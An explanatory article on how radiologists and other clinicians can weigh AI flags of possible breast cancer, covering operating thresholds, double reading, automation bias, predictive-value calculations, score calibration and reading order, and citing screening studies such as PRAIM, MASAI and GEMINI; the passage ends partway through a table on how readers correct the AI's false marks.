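# How clinicians should respond when AI flags a possible cancer

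## What an AI cancer flag is and what the clinician owes the patient

An AI flag is an output of diagnostic software that marks an image, a region of an image or a patient as possibly having cancer. Hospitals run such software on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), chest scans, colonoscopy video and patient records, and a clinician then decides what to do about each flag. In a typical case, a radiologist reads the routine screening mammogram of a woman with no symptoms and judges it normal. The software then outlines a small area in one breast as suspicious, and the radiologist must either send the case on for further assessment or keep to her first reading. Keeping to it is an override, which is a clinician's decision not to act on a flag after seeing it.

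Radiologists in Germany faced this choice 2,233 times in PRAIM, a study at 12 screening sites that Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They accepted the software's suggestion 1,077 times. Those acceptances led to 541 recalls, in which the programme called the woman back for further tests, and to 204 diagnoses of breast cancer. The other 1,156 times they overrode the flag. (Some of the study's authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software, and the radiologists chose for themselves which examinations to read with it.)

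Many hospitals now routinely use this kind of software. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used some form of AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help pick out features on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Those figures cover all types of findings, including cancer. In a smaller American survey on breast cancer alone, about 47% of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging had started using cancer-detection software, as AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reported in August 2026.

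### The forms a flag takes

When a flag appears, and who receives it, depends on how a hospital has built the software into its work.

- The software can draw marks on the images while the radiologist is reading them, often with a score alongside. She receives the flag before she has settled on a view of her own, and the software has no vote. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and found two that worked this way, one in Spain and one in the United States.
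- An alert can stay hidden until the radiologist has called the images normal. This was the PRAIM design. The software rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious but showed its alert in only 2,233, presumably because in the rest the radiologist had already raised a suspicion herself. Only a reader using the software's own viewer saw the alert. A colleague reading the same images on an ordinary viewer did not.
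- The software can serve as an independent second reader, in place of one of two radiologists. Its flag then goes to whoever settles disagreements between readers. In a leaner variant, which two of the reviewed studies simulated, the woman is due for recall if either the software or the radiologist suspects cancer, and no clinician reviews the flag first.
- A tag can appear on the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a reader. It tells the reader what to expect, or tells the service how many readers to assign. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, a mammogram with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists and one with a lower score went to a single radiologist.
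- A risk score can sit in a patient's record, where a family doctor or a specialist clinic receives it. Software may calculate it from entries such as age, symptoms and blood results, or from an image.

Unlike an outlined region, a risk score may give the clinician no particular spot to re-examine, but it can still change the patient's care. In a study by Maggie Chung and colleagues at a public hospital, software called Mirai estimated each woman's one-year risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. The hospital offered women with high scores an immediate reading and, where needed, further tests the same day. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports that 525 of 4,145 mammograms were flagged, 100 women accepted the offer, and the time to biopsy was 87.2% shorter than in a comparison group.

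### From a score to a flag

Whatever form the flag takes, the software first scores every examination, for instance from 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, and raises a flag if the score is above a set level, called the operating threshold. Nothing appears if the score is below it. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

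A Danish simulation on 257,671 screening examinations, included in a review by Sossavi and colleagues, gives an idea of how many more women are recalled when software is set to find more cancers. The software replaced the second reader, and the researchers tried two thresholds. At a score of 9.71, software and radiologist together found 5.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 2.71% of the women. At 9.57, they found 5.53 per 1,000 and recalled 3.36%. Across the whole group, the lower threshold meant roughly 100 more cancers found and 1,700 more women recalled. These are estimates from old records, and Eisemann and colleagues point out that in such studies nobody investigated the women whom only the software would have flagged, so their true outcomes are uncertain.

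The clinician using the AI rarely chooses its threshold. Many services use the manufacturer's default, while others choose a threshold to meet a target. In one Swedish simulation, researchers chose the score that would send as many cases to group discussion as two human readers did. In an Australian simulation, researchers chose the score that would flag about 4% of examinations. A threshold set on one population may also perform differently in another. Mirai's high-risk group was meant to be the top 10% of women, but it included nearly 13% of the mammograms at Chung's hospital.

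So the same product can flag many examinations in one hospital and few in another, and a radiologist who does not know the threshold cannot tell how selective the flags are. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer, called the flag's predictive value, also depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. A woman whose examination is not flagged may still have cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists sent 8,032 examinations for further discussion although the software had tagged them normal, and 20 of those women had cancer.

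### Who settles a disagreement

Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two people judge each mammogram. In Germany, two radiologists read independently. If either finds a mammogram suspicious, both readers and at least one head radiologist hold a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman. The equivalent step in the UK is arbitration. When the readers disagree, a third expert or a panel reviews the images and makes the final decision, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025).

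Of the 461,818 women in PRAIM, 54,337 had their mammograms discussed at a consensus conference, and most of those women were not recalled. The programme recalled 19,330 and found cancer in 2,881.

Under double reading, a radiologist who accepts a flag refers the case to colleagues rather than recalling the woman on her own authority. In PRAIM, about half the accepted alerts did not lead to a recall. If the radiologist wrongly rejects a flag, the second reader may still catch the cancer. Single reading, the usual practice in the United States, has neither safeguard. The woman comes back for tests if the one radiologist accepts the flag, and otherwise there is normally no follow-up until her next screen or until symptoms appear.

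Some services deliberately give the individual reader less discretion. MASAI reversed the usual default by recalling women in the top 1% of scores unless the radiologist identified an obvious false positive. EDITH, a UK trial that plans to include 660,000 women, has one arm in which every mammogram with a very high score goes to arbitration, whatever the first readers thought. The trial also tests whether software would allow one specialist to do most of the reading that now takes two, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. However, the trial's joint lead, Sian Taylor-Phillips, told LBC in *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that all clinical decisions would remain with NHS staff.

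### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means following a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to a different conclusion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI product was not real and the error rate was high, so the drop in a clinic may differ in size, but the finding that experienced readers were also misled is harder to dismiss.

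Automation complacency means checking less carefully because a machine is also checking. A radiologist who misses a faint mass because she skimmed a mammogram the software had tagged normal has been complacent, even though she followed no flag. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* makes the same distinction in older terms, which date back to work by Parasuraman and Riley in 1997. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

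PRAIM's reading times show where complacency could arise. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. The gap doesn't prove carelessness, because the tag is partly meant to save time and the tagged images were probably easier. Writers also use the term "complacency" differently. *A Conceptual Framework for Applying Ethical Principles of AI to Medical Practice* applies it to uncritical following, which is closer to automation bias, and suggests that heavy workload is a cause.

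Under-reliance, the opposite fault, is giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. It often results from false alarms. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports that frequent alerts of low specificity can produce alert fatigue and low trust. A radiologist who has correctly dismissed nineteen marks in a morning may then dismiss the twentieth, even though it is on a cancer.

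Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, show the mammogram of a 71-year-old woman with invasive cancer. Four of 14 radiologists recalled her when reading unaided, and 11 did when they could see the software's outline. The three who still missed the cancer did not necessarily rely too little on the software, since a reader can give a correct flag its proper weight and still reach the wrong conclusion.

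*MDEF-AI* notes that both faults occur in the same clinical environment. This makes blanket advice risky, because telling clinicians to trust the software more will correct some of them and push others further into error.

### Considering the flag without obeying it

Professional bodies have so far left the decision with the clinician. In *ESR Essentials*, which sets out the European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues treat AI as an optional aid. The radiologist has final responsibility for the interpretation unless the software is reading on its own. She may accept or overrule the software's findings after considering all the clinical information, and in their view she need not explain her choice in the report.

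American guidance puts more stress on a physician's responsibilities after she rejects an AI recommendation. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national body for the boards that license doctors, adopted a policy titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. According to Law360's summary, a physician's responsibilities regarding an AI tool do not end when she chooses not to follow its recommendation.

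Together, these positions amount to a duty to consider the flag with reasonable care, but not to obey it. Whether a particular override met the standard of care, meaning the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same circumstances, is a legal question. In practice, the duty begins with looking at the marked spot again, because confidence in a first reading is a poor guide to its accuracy. The *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. The experiment shows that a trained reader can fail to notice something in plain view, but the figure is weak evidence of how often radiologists miss tumours, because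 they were not looking for a gorilla.

Trial evidence also supports taking the software's findings into account. The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. These results came from radiologists working with the software, so they don't support deferring to every flag.

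A wrong override leaves a cancer untreated. It may surface as an interval cancer, diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, or as a next-round cancer, found at the following screening visit. In the UK that visit is three years away. In the meantime the tumour can grow or spread, which may make treatment harsher and less likely to succeed. Schiaffino and colleagues report a case in which the original readers did not recall a 66-year-old woman after a screening mammogram. In a retrospective study, software outlined a mass in the right breast on that mammogram. Four months after the screening, she felt an unrelated lump, and the new images led to a biopsy of the outlined area, which found a 6 mm invasive cancer. Without that lump, the cancer would probably have gone on growing unnoticed.

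Wrongly accepting an AI flag harms a woman who does not have cancer. She gets a letter asking her to return and waits, often anxiously, for the result. Further imaging may expose her to more radiation, though the EDITH registration describes the added risk as extremely small, and some women have an unnecessary, invasive biopsy. Each recall also takes up appointments and staff time. In PRAIM, 337 of the 541 women recalled after a radiologist accepted an alert did not receive a cancer diagnosis. Each was harmed far less than a woman whose cancer goes unfound for three years, but they outnumbered the 204 women whose cancers the accepted alerts helped to find.

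## Estimating the chance of cancer after a flag

When AI flags a screening mammogram, the woman usually does not have cancer, even when the software is accurate. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so wrongly flagging a small share of the healthy women produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the women with cancer.

Radiologists tend to overestimate the chance of cancer after a flag. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) told 28 radiologists how common cancer was in a group of women, how often an imaginary detection program caught it, how often the program gave false alarms, and what it had concluded about one mammogram. The radiologists could not see the image. Their estimates of the chance of cancer were on average 30 percentage points too high, and did not differ significantly whether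 0.5% or 5% of the women had cancer. Only three of the radiologists specialised in mammography, and radiologists in a clinic can see the image, so the size of the error may not carry over to practice.

### The basic calculation

The positive predictive value (PPV), counted here per flag, is the share of flagged women who have cancer:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

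Prevalence is the share of screened women who have cancer. The formula divides the number of correct flags by the total number of flags.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 7 have cancer. Software with 80% sensitivity would flag 5.6 of them on average. If its specificity is 95%, it would also flag 5% of the 993 women without cancer, or about 49.7. Of these 55.3 flags, 5.6 are cancers, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 10%.

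Real software can come close to this. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied Norwegian screening mammograms and counted the top 5% of scores as flags. Just under 90% of the flagged mammograms did not show cancer.

The same calculation can use odds, which makes it easier to add further evidence. The odds of cancer are the chance that a woman has it divided by the chance that she doesn't. In this form, Bayes' rule is:

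odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The odds of cancer before the flag are 7 to 993, or 0.00705. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 0.113 after the flag, which is a probability of 0.113 ÷ 1.113, or about 10%.

The chance of cancer before a flag depends on the patient. If a woman had a 5% chance beforehand, perhaps because she had found a lump, the same flag would raise it to about 46%, provided the software worked as well on women like her as on the screening population.

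The operating threshold matters as much. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested software from Vara, the company whose product PRAIM used. When the top 10% of scores counted as flags, the software caught 80.1% of all cancers, including interval cancers. When only the top 1% counted, it caught 50.6%. The paper's counts imply that about 6% of flags were cancers at the looser threshold and 39% at the stricter one.

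### After a reader has called the image normal

A radiologist who is considering an override has already read the image and found nothing, which is also evidence. Suppose her sensitivity is 70% and her specificity is 96%. She misses 2.1 of the 7 cancers in the invented group and correctly calls about 953 of the 993 healthy women normal. The chance of cancer among the women she calls normal is therefore 2.1 in 955, or 0.22%.

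Suppose that the software flags 40% of the cancers she missed and still flags 5% of the healthy women. Among the images she passed, it finds 0.84 cancers and raises 47.7 false alarms. When she reads an image as normal and the software flags it, the chance of cancer is therefore 0.84 ÷ 48.5, or about 1.7%. This is about 1 woman in 58, compared with 1 in 10 for flags in general.

The woman's normal reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.96, or 0.3125, and the flag that follows has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8. Together they multiply her starting odds of cancer by 2.5. So despite the normal reading, she is more likely to have cancer than she was before anyone looked at her mammogram.

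Using the software's general likelihood ratio of 16 here would give 3.4%, twice the right answer, because it assumes that the software is as good at finding the cancers this reader missed as at finding cancers overall. Multiplying the two general ratios is valid only if the reader's errors and the software's are independent, both among women with cancer and among women without it.

Among women with cancer, the AI's result and the radiologist's are clearly not independent. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), Google's mammography software flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found but only 25.0% of interval cancers, using 115,973 past examinations from five UK services. Some interval cancers grow after the screen, so a reader could not have caught all of them. But the gap also appears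 for cancers that one radiologist missed and a second found. In *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2021), an older version of Transpara outlined 89% of the cancers that both radiologists had found and 47% of those that one of them had missed, though the second group had only 15 cancers.

The 40% in the example is plausible, though the figure depends on the product and the threshold. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial software flagged 41.2% of interval cancers at three English screening centres. Several of the researchers were employed by the software's maker. In the Norwegian data, the figure was 38.2% when the top 10% of scores counted as flags and 19.0% when only the top 3% did.

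One reason for the overlap is that some tumours leave no visible sign. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look back at the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women, the radiologists still found nothing abnormal. People and software also struggle with similar kinds of visible tumours. According to *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, masses made up about 41% of the cancers the software missed and about 42% of those human readers missed.

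People and software miss some of the same cancers, but not all, so a flag on an image that a person read as normal is sometimes right. In the same comparison, calcifications (specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer) made up 27.3% of the cancers missed by people and 18.1% of those missed by software. Reviewers judged 26.0% of the human misses to be very visible in retrospect, compared with 17.1% of the software's.

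The AI's false alarms also overlap with radiologists' false alarms, but this hardly changes the result. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, scored 114,229 mammograms with Mirai, the risk model from Chung's hospital study. At a threshold that flagged about a quarter of all mammograms, Mirai flagged 37% of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled and 24% of those they had passed (calculated from the paper's counts). But radiologists pass nearly all healthy women, so the AI's false-alarm rate among the women they pass is close to its overall rate.

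Software can also flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong spot. Google's software marked the precise lesion in 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers in women screened with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. In that study, software marked the right spot in 16 cancers and the wrong spot in 11. A radiologist who checks only the marked area could therefore find good reason to dismiss the flag on a woman who does have cancer.

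### The GEMINI study

GEMINI, a study in the screening service at Aberdeen in Scotland, shows what this calculation looks like in practice. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran software called Mia on the mammograms of 10,889 women in 2023. Every mammogram first went through the usual double reading and arbitration, in which nobody saw the software's opinion. If this routine process did not recall a woman but the software had flagged her, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions outlined. (Some of the authors worked for the software's maker, but the research team ran the analysis in a workspace that the company could not enter.)

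The software flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had passed. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those recalled had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 other cancers. Seven of the 11 were invasive, and the other four were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts.

The yield was 0.8% per flag and 20% per recall. For a reader who has just opened a flagged case, the relevant figure is 0.8%. The 20% applies only after experienced readers have looked again and remain worried, and it is close to the 21.9% for the centre's routine recalls. Quoting 20% as the chance of cancer after a flag would overstate the yield about 24 times.

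The senior readers could make this distinction because they had information that the software lacked. Of the flags they dismissed, they rejected 53.6% because earlier mammograms showed no notable change and 30.2% because the marked area had benign features. Mia did not consider earlier mammograms. If the panel missed no cancers, its decision to recall a woman multiplied her odds of cancer by about 30, making it much stronger evidence than the flag.

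Martiniussen's study also suggests that earlier mammograms help radiologists assess a flag. Two radiologists reviewed mammograms with high AI scores, knowing that the women had remained free of cancer. They rated 93.3% of the images as negative when they had earlier mammograms for comparison and 58.3% when they didn't.

GEMINI's yield per flag is lower than the 1.7% in the invented example mainly because the software flagged about 13% of the women whom routine reading had passed, compared with 5% in the example. Using 13% in the example lowers its yield to 0.7%. This is close to GEMINI's yield partly by luck. GEMINI's two readers and an arbitrator should miss fewer cancers than the example's single reader, which lowers the yield, but its looser threshold should catch a larger share of the missed cancers, which raises it.

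The 0.8% is also a minimum. The other 1,290 women had no further tests at the time, and de Vries and colleagues published before the three-year follow-up data, which would reveal interval cancers, were available. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 11 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5% to 1.5%.

de Vries and colleagues also simulated a stricter threshold by keeping only the flags with higher scores.

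| | Threshold used in the clinic | Stricter threshold (simulated) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags reviewed | 1,345 | 896 |
| Women recalled | 55 | 45 |
| Cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Cancers per flag | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Cancers per recall | 20% | 22% |

The averages hardly differ, but the additional flags contributed little. The looser threshold added 449 flags, which led to 10 more recalls and the detection of one more cancer, a yield of 0.2% per additional flag. One cancer is too few to estimate that rate precisely, though one would expect lower-scoring flags to be cancer less often. PRAIM's alerts used a stricter threshold and had a higher yield than either setting here.

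The simulation assumes that the senior readers would have made the same decisions with fewer flags to review. Its results alone cannot determine whether finding one cancer justifies 449 more reviews and nine needless recalls, because that depends on how a service weighs the harms.

### What the clinician needs to know

To do this calculation for a patient, a clinician needs the prevalence of cancer among people like her, which can differ considerably from the national average. In the English data from Oberije and colleagues, routine double reading found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations in women under 60 and 10.2 per 1,000 in older women. The PPV per recall was 12.8% in the younger group and 26.2% in the older one.

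She also needs to know the threshold and how many women the software currently flags at it. Both sensitivity and specificity can change when a hospital replaces its equipment. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older type of mammography machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer type from the same manufacturer. When they ran the software in the background at two London services, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, more than twice as many as the first human reader recalled. They had to reset the threshold. In the invented example, if the software falsely flagged 10% of healthy women instead of 5%, the PPV would fall from about 10% to about 5%.

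Two error rates describe how often the software is wrong at a given threshold. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that do not have cancer, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that do. In the example, they are about 90% and 0.15%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, both rates already account for prevalence, so a clinician can apply them directly if her patients resemble those in the study.

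But the rate for all flags is the wrong one for a radiologist who has already called the image normal. In the Mirai data, 2.2% of all flagged women had cancer within a year. Among the flagged women whom the radiologist had not recalled, 66 out of 25,061 did, or 0.26%. A hospital that wants to help its radiologists decide whether to override a flag should therefore give them the false discovery rate for flags on images that a reader had passed, as well as the overall rate.

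Finally, she needs to know how the software performs in her patient's subgroup. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed this in its non-binding draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to King & Spalding's *FDA releases draft guidance on submission recommendations*, the draft recommends that labelling cover performance data, known limitations and information that puts the software's output in context. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) lists the subgroups that makers should generally analyse, including sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and imaging equipment.

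Accuracy figures for subgroups of patients can matter a great deal. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines women who have had breast surgery or have biopsy clips, the small markers doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample. The software located only 3 of 18 interval cancers in this group.

For many subgroups, though, nobody has a reliable figure. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a sound comparison requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their study included 115,973 women, but only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity.

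### Why "87% suspicious" may not mean an 87% chance

Some products show a percentage beside the mark, which a clinician could easily read as the chance of cancer. It gives that chance only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 patients with a score of 87% turn out to have cancer. Software can rank patients well from less to more suspicious without being calibrated. For instance, halving a set of correct probabilities would keep the ranking the same but make each figure wrong.

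Manufacturers use different scales for their scores. Transpara's overall score runs from 1 to 10, and *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* explains that each category contains about a tenth of normal examinations. A score of 10 therefore places a woman in roughly the top tenth of a screening population, and most women in that group do not have cancer. Lunit's software gives a malignancy score from 0% to 100% and treats anything below 10% as negative. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* reports that this cut-off gave the best results, but that does not show that 10% of women with that score have cancer. *From pixels to pathology* describes the ProFound risk model, in which a score above 0.60 counts as high risk even though the scale could in theory reach 100.

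The percentage may describe one suspicious area rather than the patient, because Transpara also scores each area separately in each view of the breast. Johansson and colleagues show one lesion that scored 79% in one view and 83% in another. Across their cases, the average score was 74% in one view and 66% in the other.

A score can also be too high because of the images used to develop the AI. Johansson and colleagues note that developers typically use image collections with far more cancers than a screening population has, and that women with cancer made up 25–42% of the groups in earlier tests of Transpara. Suppose a score of 87% was perfectly calibrated in a collection where 25% of the women had cancer. The odds of cancer at that score are 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or 6.7. Dividing by the collection's starting odds of one to three gives a likelihood ratio of about 20. In a screening population with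 7 cancers per 1,000 women, a woman with the same score would have a 12% chance of cancer.

Calibration can also vary between groups of patients. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's model was not perfectly calibrated to give a probability of disease, and that it somewhat overcalled Asian women and women in their fifties, mostly at thresholds outside the range they used. They suggest that fitting a further model to correct the scores might help standardise thresholds across sites.

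A clinician can use an AI score of 87% to rank one flag above another, but she can't treat it as the chance that her patient has cancer until a hospital or manufacturer has compared the scores with outcomes in similar patients. Even a calibrated score may need adjusting if it comes from the image alone, because it doesn't account for her having read the mammogram as normal or for any earlier mammograms she has compared.

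## Reading the images before and after seeing the flag

A radiologist's judgment that the images are normal counts as separate evidence against a flag only if she reached it before learning what the software had found. If the AI's marks were on the screen from the start, her reading is partly a response to them. Whether she sees the images or the flag first also affects how long she takes and which mistakes she is likely to make.

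### Three reading orders

In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the images and the AI's marks together and makes one decision. She may accept a wrong mark, or search less carefully where there is no mark. The effect on reading time varies between studies. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that in Singapore, consultants' average time per mammogram fell from 81 to 70 seconds with AI, and junior residents' from 70 to 50 seconds. In an experiment by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists took about 30 seconds with or without AI. Many marks can slow the reader down. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a British experiment in which cases with no marks took 25 seconds and cases with four or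 more took 34, though the heavily marked cases may also have been harder.

Alternatively, the radiologist can read the whole mammogram and record an opinion, then open the AI's result and decide whether to revise that opinion. Many approved products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. The second look probably takes extra time. The likely error is that the radiologist sticks to her first opinion when the software is right.

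The software can also show an alert only when the radiologist calls a highly suspicious mammogram normal, as it did in PRAIM. Only those cases need a second look, so this should take little extra time. But accepting the alert means reversing a decision she has just made, which again makes wrong dismissals more likely. This kind of alert also can't prevent a false alarm, because it never appears when she decides to recall a patient. And a radiologist who knows the alert is there may search less carefully.

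### What reading first changes

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) directly compared the first two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings per X-ray. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight had to record provisional answers before they saw the results, and could then revise them.

The software put a red triangle beside every finding it scored at 60% or more. This let the researchers compare findings with almost the same score, some just above the cut-off and some just below. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below. Those who answered before seeing the triangles reported 40% and 25%. The triangles influenced both groups, but they influenced the radiologists who saw them from the start more.

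Reading first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, those who read first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% compared with 96%). The two groups had almost the same overall accuracy (90% and 91%) and average time per image (about 190 seconds).

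The radiologists who read first also revised only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. So reading first protected them from some of the AI's errors, but they also missed much of the benefit of its correct answers.

These differences are small, and with 19 participants some of them could be due to chance. They were also smaller for critical findings, where the animal needed immediate care. The radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the AI's results from the start and 65% when they read the images first. If the same holds for people, reading order may matter less for a suspected cancer than for a minor finding, but the researchers ran this analysis only after seeing their main results.

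### Following wrong suggestions

Much of the concern about deference to AI in mammography comes from a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues report that wrong suggestions from an invented AI product sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the first 10 suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product before the errors began. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have graded the 12 misleading cases unaided.

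Experience helped most against false alarms. When the invented product suggested a more suspicious grade than the mammogram deserved, inexperienced radiologists were swayed more than the other groups. A later experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

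Later mammography studies compared reading with real software to unaided reading. They suggest that experienced radiologists handle a wrong mark better than a cancer the software failed to mark.

### The study of 758 examinations

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the mammograms of 379 women with breast cancer and 379 healthy women from Swedish screening records. Three radiologists double-read all 758 examinations and discussed any that either reader had found suspicious. Six weeks later, they repeated the process with Lunit's software showing its marks and scores from the start.

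| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original screening, years earlier | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

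On both measures, the radiologists' results moved closer to those of the software, which had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96% on its own. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift from a second type of automation bias, in which a reader makes more mistakes of every kind because she follows wrong suggestions. The shift can be useful if the software's threshold is sensible, since it trades one type of error for the other and makes readers more consistent with each other.

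The loss of 23 cancers is hard to interpret because half the women in the study had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in ordinary screening. Nobody told the radiologists this, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that they gradually noticed and began recalling women on weaker suspicion. This would explain why they recalled a third of the healthy women when reading without AI. The researchers had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so using it brought the study's radiologists closer to normal practice. In a real service, readers already have a specificity of about 98%, so the software would raise it much less, and perhaps no cancers would be lost.

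Adjusting the figures to a realistic prevalence doesn't solve the problem. Among 1,000 women of whom 7 have cancer, the study's rates would mean about 186 fewer false recalls and 0.4 fewer cancers found. But the baseline for that calculation is a recall rate of a third among healthy women, which would be unacceptable in any screening programme. The radiologists also always read the cases without AI first, so some of the change may have come from the second reading.

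In the study, the two radiologists who shared the role of first reader dropped 21% of their positive readings after seeing the AI's result, and the second reader dropped 41%. Between 31% and 38% of these reversals were wrong, because the woman had cancer. Nearly all of them involved suspicions that the radiologist had given the lowest positive grade. Readers gave up only 8% of positive readings with calcifications, but 17–29% of those with architectural distortion, a subtle pulling of the breast tissue out of its normal pattern. A radiologist who has noticed a faint distortion is therefore at particular risk of abandoning a correct suspicion because the AI did not flag it.

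*Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* reports a similar pattern in a smaller experiment. With AI support, radiologists' sensitivity fell from 89.5% to 86.8%, and the share of their marks that were cancers rose from 72.9% to 83.2%. Neither change was statistically significant.

### How often readers correct the AI's false alarms

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examined how radiologists review marks made by AI or by another radiologist. Either the AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. One of four other radiologists then saw the images with the boxes and made the final decision. The boxes looked the same whoever had drawn them, and the researchers revealed the first reader's identity in a random half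 of cases. At least one author was affiliated with the software's maker, Hera-MI.

The second readers' success in removing the AI's false marks depended on what it had marked:

| What the AI had wrongly marked | False marks corrected |
|---|---:|
| Benign macrocalcifications (coarse specks of calcium) | 63% (29 of 46) |
| Benign microcalcifications (fine specks) | 46% (81 of 177) |
| Benign masses | 21% (9 of 42) |

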